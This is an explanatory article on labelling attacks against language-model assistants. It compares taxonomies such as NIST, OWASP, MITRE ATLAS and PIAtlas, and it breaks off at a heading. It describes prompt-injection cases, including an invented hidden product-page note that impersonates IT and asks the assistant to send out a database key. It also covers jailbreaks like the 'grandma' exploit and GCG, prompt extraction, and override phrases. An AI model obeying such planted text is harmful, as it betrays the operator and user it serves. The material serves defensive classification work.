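# Classifying attacks on language-model assistants: prompt injection, scraping, social engineering, credential fishing and "unknown"

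## The interface, the attackers and the five labels

A language-model assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language by passing them to a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Some assistants are chat windows on a company's website, while others receive requests from other software through a programming interface. Agents are models that can also act through tools, for example by browsing the web, sending mail or running code. Any point where outside text or requests reach a model is a language-model interface, and people attack all of these.

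Some attackers want to use the model for free, some want private data or passwords, and some want to turn the assistant against the person it serves. The people who run assistants sort these attacks into classes. One compact scheme has five labels: prompt injection, scraping, social engineering, credential fishing and unknown.

The model is only part of what comes under attack. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) define a "large language model system" to include the prompts, retrieval components, memory, tools, monitoring and human operators. They point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. So it helps to know what happens to a request as it passes through the system.

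### One request from start to finish

In an invented example, a camping gear shop runs an assistant on its website. A customer asks it which of two tents is lighter and wants that one added to the basket.

1. The shop's software begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which customers normally never see. This one tells the model to be polite, to discuss only camping gear and to keep wholesale prices private.
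2. The software adds the customer's message.
3. It fetches the two product pages, customer reviews included, and adds their text as well.
4. The model reads everything collected so far. All the text that a model reads before it answers is its context.
5. The model produces a tool call, a structured request for the shop's software to do something, in this case to put a tent in the basket. The software does it and adds the result to the context. An agent may go round this loop many times.
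6. The model writes its reply to the customer.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is data (retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, stored memories and messages from other agents). Developers intend the model to follow s and u and to treat d only as material to work on. In the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, the operator's prompt takes precedence over the user's message, and a web page or uploaded file has no authority.

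Models do not reliably keep to this. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many of the weaknesses to a design in which instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. For example, a sentence in a tent review arrives in the same stream as the shop's own rules. The taxonomy compares this design to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

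An outsider can therefore insert text at step 2 by typing it, at step 3 by writing something that the software will later fetch, or at step 5 through tool results.

Information leaves the assistant through replies and tool calls. A reply can reveal the system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues report that, for certain models and datasets, a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the prompts. Someone who collects thousands of replies can copy a good part of a catalogue or of the model's capabilities. A tool call can send a private document to a stranger's address. Fetching a web page moves information both ways, since the agent reveals the address it requests and then reads whatever comes back.

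### Three attackers

The hostile user types directly into the assistant. Vassilev and colleagues call this capability "query access". In the camping shop, this user might be a visitor trying to get the wholesale prices.

A third party can attack an assistant without opening the chat window, by planting text in a review, a web page or an email that the assistant may later read. Vassilev and colleagues call this capability "resource control". The user in the conversation is usually innocent and often the victim.

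The automated client is software that sends requests in bulk, often from many accounts so that no single one stands out. The closest match in Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's list of attackers is an adversary who submits many queries and adjusts them based on the responses. The match is loose because a client that only collects answers does not need to adjust its queries.

These attackers leave evidence in different places. The hostile user's attack is in the message, and the planted text is in the retrieved material. The automated client may leave nothing odd in any one request. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a working taxonomy from the security company's research team, reports that attempts to copy a model or extract its training data often look like normal activity until someone measures query patterns over time. An analyst who sees only the users' messages could miss both the planted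 review and the pattern across accounts.

One person can play more than one of these roles, so knowing who the attacker is narrows down the label but doesn't determine it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an adversary who begins as an ordinary user, poisons a public web page, waits for an agent to retrieve it and then uses the agent's behaviour to gain further access.

The five labels cover attacks on an assistant, not crimes committed with one. If a fraudster has a chatbot draft a fake delivery notice and emails it to strangers, the fraudster has not attacked the chatbot. Sophos makes the same distinction, between malicious use of AI and malicious targeting of AI, because a headline that "AI-related incidents" are up 300% is uninformative if the figure combines a machine-written phishing email with a coding agent that pulled in a compromised software package. Some cases are close to the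 line. If planted text causes the camping shop's assistant to ask customers for their passwords, the victims are human, but the case is in scope because the attacker reached them by subverting the assistant.

### The five labels

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that gets a model to override the instructions of its operator or user. For example, a tent maker might post a review of its own tent with a line asking shopping assistants to rank that tent first, whatever the customer wants. Injection is direct when the user types the text and indirect when the attacker plants it in material the model reads, such as this review.

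Scraping is the systematic, usually automated collection of a model's outputs, or of the data behind it, against the operator's terms. For example, forty accounts might ask the camping assistant to describe every product in order of stock number, while a rival's website fills up with the answers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) covers more serious attacks, which use only queries to recover a working replica of a model, training data containing personal details, or a system prompt. Training another model on the collected outputs is called distillation.

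Social engineering means getting a person or a model to comply through deception or pressure, such as false authority, urgency or a plausible story. For example, a visitor tells the camping assistant that she is the regional manager, that an auditor is waiting on the line and that she needs the staff discount immediately. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which draws on case studies of deployed agents, found that such attacks dominated. Adversaries used ordinary language to exploit the agents' compliance, along with framing, urgency and doubt about who was speaking. The border between social engineering and prompt injection is not settled. *Agents of Chaos* treats prompt injection as a similar weakness, while IBM's documentation for testing agents lists the two as separate attacks, defining injection as inserting malicious instructions and social engineering as exploiting trust.

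Credential fishing is trying to obtain passwords, keys, tokens or login codes from an assistant or, through it, from its user. ("Phishing" is the usual spelling when people are deceived.) A visitor who asks the camping assistant for its key to the stock database is fishing, even if the assistant refuses. Some of the alerts that feed this label miss refused attempts. For example, Microsoft's "credential theft attempts" alert for models on its Azure cloud goes off only when the model's response contains a credential.

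Failed attempts also count under the other labels, and they account for much of the labelling. Damianakis and Psounis collected the entries to two public injection competitions, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions succeeded.

"Unknown" means that the labeller cannot determine the class. Suppose a filter blocked a message to the camping assistant and a storage fault then destroyed all but its first three words. The message was probably hostile, but the labeller can't tell what kind of attack it was. The five-label scheme has no "other" label, which would cover attacks that the labeller can identify but that are not on the list, such as flooding the assistant with enormous requests to run up the shop's bill.

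No standard seems to define these five labels as a set. NIST's index sorts attacks on generative AI by what they damage. Its headings are availability, integrity, privacy, misuse and the supply chain, and prompt injection appears under four of the five. The index does not include social engineering, credential fishing or scraping. Vassilev and colleagues discuss scraping, but they mean developers gathering their own training data from the web.

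The other obvious place to look is the top-ten list of risks for language-model applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that published a new edition in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives all ten categories, and prompt injection is the only one of the five labels among them. Two others come close:

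- "Unbounded consumption" includes the theft of intellectual property by cloning a model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. That overlaps with scraping, but the category also takes in attacks that only disrupt a service or run up its costs.
- "Sensitive information disclosure" covers leaked credentials, including ones that a user typed in by accident and nobody was fishing for.

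The mismatch is understandable, since OWASP lists risks to an application and some of them, such as misinformation, need no attacker at all.

There is no consensus elsewhere either. Damianakis and Psounis reviewed 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and label schemes and conclude that the standards bodies share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. The five labels are best treated as a working scheme, since the four named classes do not all describe the same kind of thing. Anyone who uses the scheme should record the definitions with the data.

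### Who assigns labels, and to what

Security analysts do much of the labelling, and they have to decide what to do next when they see an alert or a user's complaint. Sophos recommends giving an incident a quick, specific label when it comes in and analysing it in detail afterwards. The early label matters because different attacks need different remedies, and throttling an account, for example, does nothing about a poisoned review. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang pair the adversary who sends many queries with throttling and anomaly detection, and the one who plants content with source allowlists, provenance labels and isolation of the untrusted text.

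Managers and standards bodies want labels for counting, but the counts can conflict with expert judgement. For its 2026 list, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' judgement with thousands of real incidents. The experts ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten by raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the counts cannot confirm it, because an attack can have few recorded incidents either because teams defend against it well or because it is rare. Labelling habits could also lower the count, since someone reporting a data leak caused by injection may have recorded only the leak.

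Researchers and engineers need labelled examples to train and test detectors. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. None of the more than twenty datasets they surveyed used a standard set of categories. Some recorded only whether a text was an attack, while others had free-form descriptions of the technique. A detector trained on one dataset's categories is hard to score against another's.

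Anyone setting up a scheme has to decide whether an attack can have more than one label. If the supposed regional manager asks for the database key instead of a discount, she is doing both social engineering and credential fishing. A single-label scheme records only one of these, though its totals add up to the number of attacks. A multi-label scheme records both, but a hundred attacks may then produce 130 labels, and readers of the resulting chart need to know that.

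Researchers tend to favour multiple labels. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang do not treat attack names as mutually exclusive. Damianakis and Psounis found that attacks usually combine several techniques, but their categories describe how an attacker builds the text, so their finding does not show how often these five labels overlap.

The other decision is the unit of analysis, meaning whether a label applies to a message, a session, an account or a whole campaign. Suppose the forty scraping accounts each asked 250 questions in the same week that the assistant read one planted review. The shop would record 10,000 cases of scraping and one of injection if it counted messages, but one of each if it counted campaigns.

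The unit also determines what a labeller can see. Damianakis and Psounis label single attack instructions and split conversations into turns. That suits injection, where the hostile text is visible in the turn itself. It would fail for scraping, because a question about the weight of a tent is not an attack, and a labeller would need to see the account or the campaign to know that it was one of 10,000. Two labellers who work with different units cannot calculate how well they agree, since they have not labelled the same things. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce.

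## Choosing what a label should record

The four named labels mix methods with goals. Prompt injection is a mechanism, and social engineering is a means of persuasion. Credential fishing and scraping are goals, and the attacker pursues scraping by volume.

A label could record at least four things about an attack: its goal (what the attacker wants), its technique (how the attacker gets compliance), its delivery (how the attack arrives) and its target (who or what the attacker deceives). In the table below, "any" means the label applies whatever form that part of the attack takes.

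| Label | Goal | Technique | Delivery | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Any | Text that overrides the operator's or user's instructions | Any (the user types it, or the model reads it in other material) | A model |
| Scraping | A large collection of outputs, or of the data behind them | Any (plain questions are often enough) | Many requests, usually automated | Often nobody |
| Social engineering | Any | Deception or pressure | Any | A person or a model |
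| Credential fishing | Passwords, keys, tokens or login codes | Any | Any | An assistant, or its user |

Any two of these labels can apply to the same attack, even if both depend on the same column. Scraping and credential fishing both depend on the goal, and a bot that harvests login codes from thousands of conversations is doing both. Prompt injection and social engineering both depend on the technique, and an attack may use both by making a false claim of authority to get a model to drop its instructions.

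In an invented case, the camping shop's assistant fetches a tent maker's product page that contains a hidden note. The note claims to come from the shop's IT department, warns that an audit starts in ten minutes and asks the assistant to send the stock database key to an outside address. This is prompt injection, because the hidden text is meant to override the operator's instructions. It is also social engineering, because the note impersonates the IT department and sets a deadline, and credential fishing, because it asks for a key. The three labels describe different aspects of the attack, so an analyst who can pick only one must choose which aspect to record.

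Damianakis and Psounis provide some evidence of how common one of these overlaps is. Their scheme, PIAtlas, describes how attackers build injected text. One of its six classes is social engineering, in which the text offers a claim about the speaker or the real world as a reason to comply. The five-label scheme defines social engineering in much the same way. They found it in about 29% of the attack templates from thirteen public benchmarks, and in 67% of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant that had working defences. A correction based on human labels lowered the LLMail-Inject figure to 59%.

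Neither figure shows what real attackers do, because benchmark designers choose what to include and the LLMail-Inject sample overrepresents attempts that triggered the email tool. Still, a scheme that labels all of these attacks only as prompt injection would miss a lot of social engineering.

### Five tests for a set of labels

People who classify ordinary computer attacks had already faced this problem. In 1998 John Howard and Thomas Longstaff, who were working on a common language for security incidents, wrote that a good taxonomy's categories should be, among other things, mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable and useful.

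Categories are mutually exclusive if nothing fits two of them. The five labels are not mutually exclusive, because the hidden note fits more than one. This overlap does the most damage in a single-label scheme, where two careful analysts can follow the definitions and still label the note differently.

Categories are exhaustive if everything fits somewhere. The five labels fail this test too, and they leave out more than the missing "other" label might suggest. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) sorted the attacks described in 932 research papers into 507 types. In 377 of these types, the attacker aims to get around a model's safety training. Many of them are jailbreaks, and a jailbreak need not be an injection. Damianakis and Psounis point out that an injection has to override an operator's or user's instructions, whereas a jailbreak attacks the safety training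 itself. Someone who gets a model with no system prompt to write something it was trained to refuse has not overridden any such instructions. Unless the attempt involved deception or pressure, none of the four named attacks fits it. "Unknown" would also be wrong, because the labeller knows what happened.

Those 377 are types of attack described in the literature, so the count doesn't measure how often a shop's assistant would face one. Most deployed assistants have a system prompt, and a jailbreak will often override it. A labelling guide still needs a rule for jailbreaks, because without one some labellers will probably call them all injection and others will not.

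A category is unambiguous if its definition leaves no doubt about what belongs in it. "Prompt injection" is ambiguous because researchers define it differently. Iyer and colleagues reserve the term for instructions that arrive through external data such as web pages, files and tool descriptions, and they classify instructions that the user types as jailbreaking. Vassilev and colleagues and Damianakis and Psounis both include direct injection, in which the user types the instructions. An analyst who merges a dataset that uses the narrow definition with one that uses the broad definition will undercount direct injection without seeing any error. Scraping has a less definite boundary, since it depends on the operator's terms and on how many requests count as systematic.

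A scheme is repeatable if labelling the same attack again gives the same result. Goals seem easier to label repeatably than techniques. When a second language model re-sorted 200 of Iyer and colleagues' attacks, it agreed with the first on the attacker's goal for 94.5% of them but on goal and technique together for only 80.5%, and most disagreements were about technique. This advantage depends on the goal being visible. The label "credential fishing" should therefore depend only on what the attacker asks for, such as a database key, because the text doesn't show what the attacker plans to do with it.

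The five labels do best on usefulness. Each label except "unknown" suggests a different response: isolating planted text, throttling scrapers, checking claims of authority outside the conversation, and replacing leaked keys. Damianakis and Psounis make a separate defence one of their conditions for adding a class to PIAtlas, and Iyer and colleagues define each technique by the defence it gets past. A scheme that fails the first two tests can still be worth having if it helps the right people respond correctly.

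### How published schemes divide the field

Published schemes for classifying attacks differ in which feature they put first, so each one classifies the hidden note differently.

Vassilev and colleagues organize the NIST taxonomy first by the attacker's objective, such as damage to privacy, then by the capability the attacker needs, such as query access or resource control, and finally by the particular attack. Prompt injection appears under several objectives because the same technique can serve different goals. It has the same identifier, NISTAML.018, wherever it appears in the index, so an analyst can count by either attack or objective.

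The hidden note would be an indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy and needs control of a resource. That description is fairly complete, but it leaves out the fake IT department. The scheme also requires the labeller to know the attacker's objective. If a filter had caught a shorter note that only told the assistant to ignore its instructions and open another page, the objective might have been theft, false answers or disruption. Scraping fits awkwardly too. The nearest entry is "model extraction", which Vassilev and colleagues define as learning about a model's architecture and parameters through specially crafted queries, but a rival who copies product descriptions is not learning about the model.

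MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. It arranges techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at successive stages, and one attack can involve several techniques. Going by the techniques Damianakis and Psounis list from their review of the August 2026 release, the hidden note would count as indirect prompt injection followed by exfiltration through an agent's tools. Recording each step suits an investigator who wants to reconstruct an incident, but someone counting attacks has to decide which step represents the whole attack.

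ATLAS divides prompt injection into direct, indirect and triggered forms. These forms record how and when the text takes effect, but not why the model complied. Among the techniques for language models, persuasion appears only in a list of strategies under "LLM jailbreak".

The OWASP top ten list of risks mixes attacks, results and weaknesses. SC Media gives the first three as prompt injection, which is an attack; sensitive information disclosure, which is a result; and excessive agency, a weakness in which an agent has more power than its job requires. The hidden note could involve all three, since a shopping assistant has no obvious reason to hold a database key that it can send to strangers. Another of the ten, "hidden context exposure", seems to fit a stolen system prompt best.

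The list can help a developer decide what to fix first, but its categories make poor labels for attacks. The mixture may also affect the counts. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgement and the incident record agreed most clearly on excessive agency. They disagreed sharply about prompt injection. This may be because investigators can see afterwards that an agent had too much power but may never find the text that misled it.

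OWASP's prompt injection entry records more detail. According to Damianakis and Psounis, it describes an injection by the surface it arrives on, how it spreads and how the attacker encodes it. OWASP also has a separate top ten for agents, which Damianakis and Psounis read but left out of their detailed comparison because it classifies risks rather than attack text.

### Crossing two questions, or keeping to one

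Iyer and colleagues, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, classify attacks in a grid, with four rows for what the attacker is after and six columns for the technique. They call the rows "targets" and take them from STRIDE, an established list of six kinds of threat to software. They leave out two of the six, spoofing and repudiation, as irrelevant to attacks on a running model. The numbers in the grid represent types of attack in their taxonomy.

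| What the attacker is after | Instructional | Persuasion and deception | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safety training | 78 | 108 | 125 | 53 | 0 | 13 | 377 |
| Hijacking the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 | 0 | 68 |
| Extracting information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 35 |
| Disrupting the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |

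Instructional attacks exploit a model's failure to rank one instruction above another. Obfuscation gets past input filters. Cross-modal attacks use images, audio or video to get around safety measures designed for text. Indirect injection exploits a model's failure to tell trusted sources from untrusted ones. Attacks on model internals probe or interfere with the model's computation.

The grid is meant to give each type of attack in the papers that Iyer and colleagues collected exactly one cell. The hidden note should go in the cell for "extracting information" and "indirect injection", but that cell contains no attack types. Iyer and colleagues call this a gap in the literature. Yet when they map existing benchmarks onto the same grid, they put the data-theft tests from InjecAgent and AgentDojo in that cell.

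Data theft through planted text exists, and researchers test for it. Papers that describe it have presumably ended up in the row for hijacking, since an agent usually has to do something to leak data. Iyer and colleagues have an explicit rule that separates harmful output from harmful action, but it doesn't settle cases where the action is the theft. Forcing each attack into one cell therefore has a serious drawback, because someone who read only the grid might conclude that nobody steals data this way.

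Iyer and colleagues give a different explanation for two more of the empty cells, saying that an attack there would have to defeat two defences at once. For example, planted text that aims to bypass safety training typically contains persuasion or obfuscation. The techniques overlap in practice, as the five labels do, and a rule that puts each attack in one cell hides this overlap without removing it.

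Damianakis and Psounis take the opposite approach with PIAtlas and keep to one question, which is how the attacker constructs the text. They deliberately set aside three other matters:

- the goal, such as stealing a key
- the delivery, such as hiding a note on a product page
- the search method, meaning how the attacker found wording that works

PIAtlas would record both a direct instruction and social engineering in the hidden note. It labels spans, the shortest stretches of text that each do one job. A span normally has one class, though obfuscation can share a span with another class because it rewrites the words. An attack can have all the classes found in its spans. This is a neat way around the first test, because the classes can stay distinct while attacks combine them.

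PIAtlas is also exhaustive in a sense, but partly because any injection that passes none of the other tests counts as "instruction manipulation". Most injections that do pass another test are put in that class too. It ended up on 99% of the benchmark templates, so the label is not much help to someone sorting a queue of alerts.

The larger drawback of PIAtlas is that it leaves out the attacker's goal, such as credential fishing or scraping, and the method of delivery. Prompt injection cannot be a label within it either, because it is the subject of the whole scheme. Delivery can matter a great deal. In August 2025 the browser company Brave disclosed an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. The attack text was a plain instruction, and the ingenuity lay in hiding it behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. PIAtlas classifies the instruction and ignores the spoiler tag. Damianakis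 and Psounis acknowledge this limitation. They examined thirteen disclosed incidents and found that in many of them the ingenuity lay in the delivery.

The next table shows where the four names end up. Entries for scraping and credential fishing are often only the nearest match.

| Scheme | Prompt injection | Scraping | Social engineering | Credential fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | An attack that appears under several objectives | Model, prompt or data extraction | No entry of its own | A privacy compromise |
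| OWASP top ten | The first entry | Partly "unbounded consumption" | No entry of its own | "Sensitive information disclosure" |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique with three forms | Data leakage or system prompt extraction | Some strategies under "LLM jailbreak" | Data leakage or exfiltration through an agent's tools |
| Four-by-six grid | A column for planted text; typed text goes mostly under "instructional" | The row for extracting information | The column for persuasion and deception | The row for extracting information |
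| PIAtlas | The subject of the whole scheme | Outside the scheme | One of six classes | Outside the scheme |

The schemes handle scraping worst. Every scheme that covers it classifies it by what the attacker takes, and the schemes consider the volume of requests mostly for attacks that exhaust a service. A shop using one of them could record that information had leaked but still have no category for forty accounts asking polite questions.

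### One attack under 29 names

The five schemes are a small sample. Damianakis and Psounis reviewed 44 earlier schemes, which contained 1,488 categories in total, and matched 779 of the categories to at least one PIAtlas class. The other 709, almost half, described something else, such as the attacker's goal, the delivery or the stage of the attack. Most of the 44 schemes organised attacks by one of these other properties or mixed several.

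Even the schemes that classify attacks by how they are constructed divide them differently. HackAPrompt lists 29 techniques, another scheme lists five, and PIAtlas puts most handwritten attacks under "manual template". Damianakis and Psounis report that none of the 1,488 categories they matched to PIAtlas required a seventh class. This is limited support for the scheme, because they did the matching themselves and a scheme with such a broad default class would rarely need another.

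Only 8 of the 29 schemes in the main comparison have a category for text that imitates the system's own formatting, such as a fake marker for an operator's message. ATLAS has one, but NIST and OWASP do not. About three quarters of the LLMail-Inject templates used this trick, and an analyst labelling them with any of the other 21 schemes would have had no category for it.

Names for individual attacks are also inconsistent. Iyer and colleagues found 29 names across 376 papers for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for a string of characters that gets a model to comply with a request when added to it. Another attack, AutoDAN, had 11 names across 259 papers. In all, Iyer and colleagues extracted 6,366 mentions of attacks and merged them into 2,521 distinct ones. Only 2.1% of those matched an entry in their taxonomy by exact name, and a language model had to match 95.2% by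 meaning.

Labels vary in spelling and abbreviation, and people also use one name for both a method and its product. GCG, for example, is a method for finding attacks, and the attack is the string it finds. Iyer and colleagues count "GCG" and "adversarial suffix" separately for this reason, and in their grid they classify GCG by the string it produces. Damianakis and Psounis also classify the string by its form and treat the search separately. Classifying by the string makes sense for labelling logs, because a labeller can see gibberish at the end of a message but usually can't tell what software produced it.

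A longer list of labels does not solve the problem. Of the 507 types in Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, 60 are catch-alls that each cover ten or more distinct attacks. The largest, for small alterations to images, covers 126. Another 106 types contain no attacks, because the researchers added them from other security literature or their own reasoning about what attackers might do.

Having only five labels reduces confusion over names, but outside reports still use their own terms. One team may use "instruction hijacking" for what another calls direct prompt injection, and "model extraction" may or may not mean scraping. A written list of aliases, with each source's definition, prevents people from mistaking a new name for a new kind of attack.

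### Keeping the parts beside the label

None of the published schemes could simply replace the five labels, since each leaves out something that the labels record. A shop could instead keep the five labels and store the four parts of the attack next to them. The record for the hidden note might look like this:

- Goal: the key to the stock database
- Technique: a planted instruction, with false authority and urgency
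- Delivery: a tent maker's product page that the assistant fetched
- Target: the assistant
- Labels: prompt injection, social engineering, credential fishing

Anyone who has the definitions can check the labels against the fields. Another team can also work out most of its own categories from the same record, whether it uses the NIST taxonomy or ATLAS. Similarly, Damianakis and Psounis classify their merged dataset only by construction, but they keep the delivery and each source's original labels as additional information.

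OWASP has published a crosswalk that links its guidance to other security frameworks. Tools like this can save a lot of work, but they can't supply details that nobody recorded. If the shop had recorded only "prompt injection", a crosswalk would not show that the attacker wanted a key.

The extra fields take time to fill in, and each one gives two labellers another chance to disagree. A small team might reasonably fill in only the fields it will use. An analyst stopping an attack needs the delivery field most, because it shows which page to block or which account to suspend. A manager counting harm needs the goal field. An engineer training a detector that reads one message at a time needs labels that depend on the message's text, which rules out most scraping.

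## Recognising prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that overrides an operator's or user's instructions. This definition is hard to apply to a log entry because the same sentence can be an attack in a product review, a legitimate request in a chat window and a quotation in a security blog. A labeller needs to know who wrote the text and which instructions were already in force.

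### The formal definition

Damianakis and Psounis formally define prompt injection in terms of the context, C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the fetched data. The attacker gets a text, x, into u for a direct injection or into d for an indirect one. The attacker writes x so that the model will treat it as a high-authority instruction and produce a response, R, that breaks the rules in s or goes against what the user wanted in u.

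The attacker has an objective, O, and a yes-or-no test called JUDGE determines whether R achieves it. A model may answer the same context differently on different occasions, so the attacker looks for the text with the best odds:

maximise over x: Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = true]

In the camping shop, x might be a line in a tent review, O a recommendation for that tent, and R the assistant's reply to a customer who asked for the lightest tent. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens, so nobody can list all the injections in advance. Labellers also count failed attempts, so they have to judge what the attacker designed x to do, even if the model ignored it.

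Planted text can skew a recommendation, but Vassilev and colleagues also describe injections that give the model a long task to finish before it can reply, or that forbid it to use its search tool. An email containing an injection could also make an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, spreading the attack like a computer worm.

It is sometimes unclear whether an injection is direct or indirect. For example, a customer might paste a tent maker's email into the chat and ask what it means, not knowing that one line is aimed at the assistant. That line is now in u, so the injection is direct if only its position counts. But Damianakis and Psounis also describe the direct attacker as someone acting as the user, and this customer is a victim. The injection is better recorded as indirect, since blocking the customer would not stop the tent maker.

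### Tiers of authority

The definition depends on which text has authority over which. Damianakis and Psounis summarise the documents of several vendors as a set of tiers:

| Authority | Text |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The model developer's hard rules and safety training |
| Full | The system prompt of the platform that provides the model |
| High | The operator's system prompt and most tool definitions |
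| Medium | The user's messages and settings |
| Low or none, depending on the vendor | The model's own earlier replies and working notes |
| None | Web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files, tool results, messages from other agents, automatically saved memories, and text quoted inside a user's message |

By default, text from a lower tier must not override an instruction from a higher one, however official it sounds. An injection is an attempt to break this rule anywhere below the top tier, which is the target of jailbreaks.

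I say "by default" because people can legitimately change some higher-level instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. For example, the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default policy against abuse. In the camping shop, a customer who asks for replies in Spanish is probably changing a default that the shop doesn't mind them changing, but one who tells the assistant to forget the rule about wholesale prices is trying to change a rule that is up to the shop.

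Users can also authorise the assistant to follow instructions in a document. If a customer asks the assistant to plan a packing list by following the steps on a web page, it should follow those steps, but not a line on the same page that tells it to email the customer's address to the site.

### Three questions for a labeller

The definition and the tiers can be turned into three questions:

1. Whose text is it?
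2. Which trusted instruction does it contradict?
3. Would obeying it serve someone other than the person who gave that instruction?

A customer asks a shopping assistant for the lightest tent, and the assistant finds a review instructing shopping assistants to rank one particular tent first. The review is a prompt injection because the tent's maker wrote it, the instruction contradicts the customer's request, and following it would benefit the maker.

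Another reviewer writes, "Ignore the instructions in the box and peg out the corners first." Many filters look for the phrase "ignore the instructions", but here the reviewer is telling tent owners to ignore a leaflet. The answer to the second question is "none", so this is not an injection.

A customer who types "Ignore my last message, I meant the two-person tent" is not attempting prompt injection. The message contradicts a trusted instruction, but the customer gave that instruction and may withdraw it.

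The second question is often the hardest to answer because the labeller may not have the system prompt. The labeller can usually assume that a company's support bot has instructions to stick to the company's business. A bare model accessed through an API may have no instructions to override, so the labeller should check for them before calling a typed message an injection.

### Injections and jailbreaks

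A jailbreak attacks a model's safety training, and Damianakis and Psounis give cases that fit only one of the two definitions:

- A user who gets a support bot to recommend a competitor has carried out an injection but not a jailbreak. No safety training forbids a model to recommend another shop, so the user has broken only the operator's rules.
- The "grandma" exploit, in which the user asks the model to play a grandmother whose bedtime stories contain the forbidden material, is only a jailbreak when the user sends it to a model with no system prompt to override.

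An attack can also be both. A visitor might get the camping assistant to drop its rule about discussing only camping gear, and then to write something its safety training forbids. The label should be prompt injection, because the visitor overrode the shop's instructions, and the forbidden content should be recorded as the goal.

Damianakis and Psounis had to distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaks when they assembled their corpus. They kept a dataset in which harmful requests arrive inside retrieved data, because those requests replace the user's task. They judged 20 of the 24 templates from Agent-SafetyBench to be jailbreaks aimed at safety training, and they say analysts can leave that source out.

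### The dispute over scope

Definitions differ on whether a user can carry out a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for attacks in which a third party, "not the user nor the AI", misleads the model by putting malicious instructions into the conversation. (OpenAI also calls this a type of social engineering.) Vassilev and colleagues, and also Damianakis and Psounis, count attacks by a hostile user as well.

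"Prompt injection" originally had a broader meaning than OpenAI's. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) explains that he coined the term in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, because developers were combining trusted instructions with untrusted input. His example is an app that tells a model to translate whatever the user types into French. The user is the attacker and types a request for a pirate poem, which the model may well follow instead of translating.

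Willison objects to classifying jailbreaks as prompt injection. People who had not heard of SQL injection guessed that "prompt injection" meant putting a bad prompt into a chatbot, which he calls jailbreaking. He has made the point repeatedly, including in a 2024 post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". He also complained that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of injection.

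The 2025 edition largely resolves that complaint. Vassilev and colleagues now use "direct prompting attack" for any attack by the main user, and they define direct injection and jailbreaks separately under that heading. The separation isn't complete. They still describe ways to keep users from getting harmful content as defences against "direct prompt injection", and they list jailbreaking among the techniques for attacking through planted text, although their glossary defines it as an attack by the main user.

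According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, both OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS still class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Some people have moved towards separating the two. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, a researcher credits a discussion on X that included Willison with changing his mind about how they are related.

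Whether an incident counts as prompt injection can depend on the definition. In January 2024, customers of the delivery company DPD found that its support bot would swear if they told it to, and DPD switched the bot off. Willison (2025) quotes an article in *The Economist* that gives this as an example of prompt injection. It was not one by OpenAI's definition, because no third party was involved. It was a direct injection by Damianakis and Psounis's definition, assuming that swearing broke DPD's instructions to the bot. Willison would presumably call it a jailbreak, since he uses that word in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* for directly tricking a model into something embarrassing. His distinction is hard to apply here, because a support bot also joins a company's instructions to whatever the customer types.

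OpenAI's definition makes sense for a personal assistant, where the user is the one who needs protecting. A shop also needs to protect its rules from its users. If the camping shop adopted OpenAI's definition, a visitor's order to reveal wholesale prices, made without any deception, would fit none of the four named labels. It is better to include direct injection and record "direct" or "indirect" alongside the label. Anyone who prefers OpenAI's definition can then count only the indirect attacks.

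### Six ways to construct an injection

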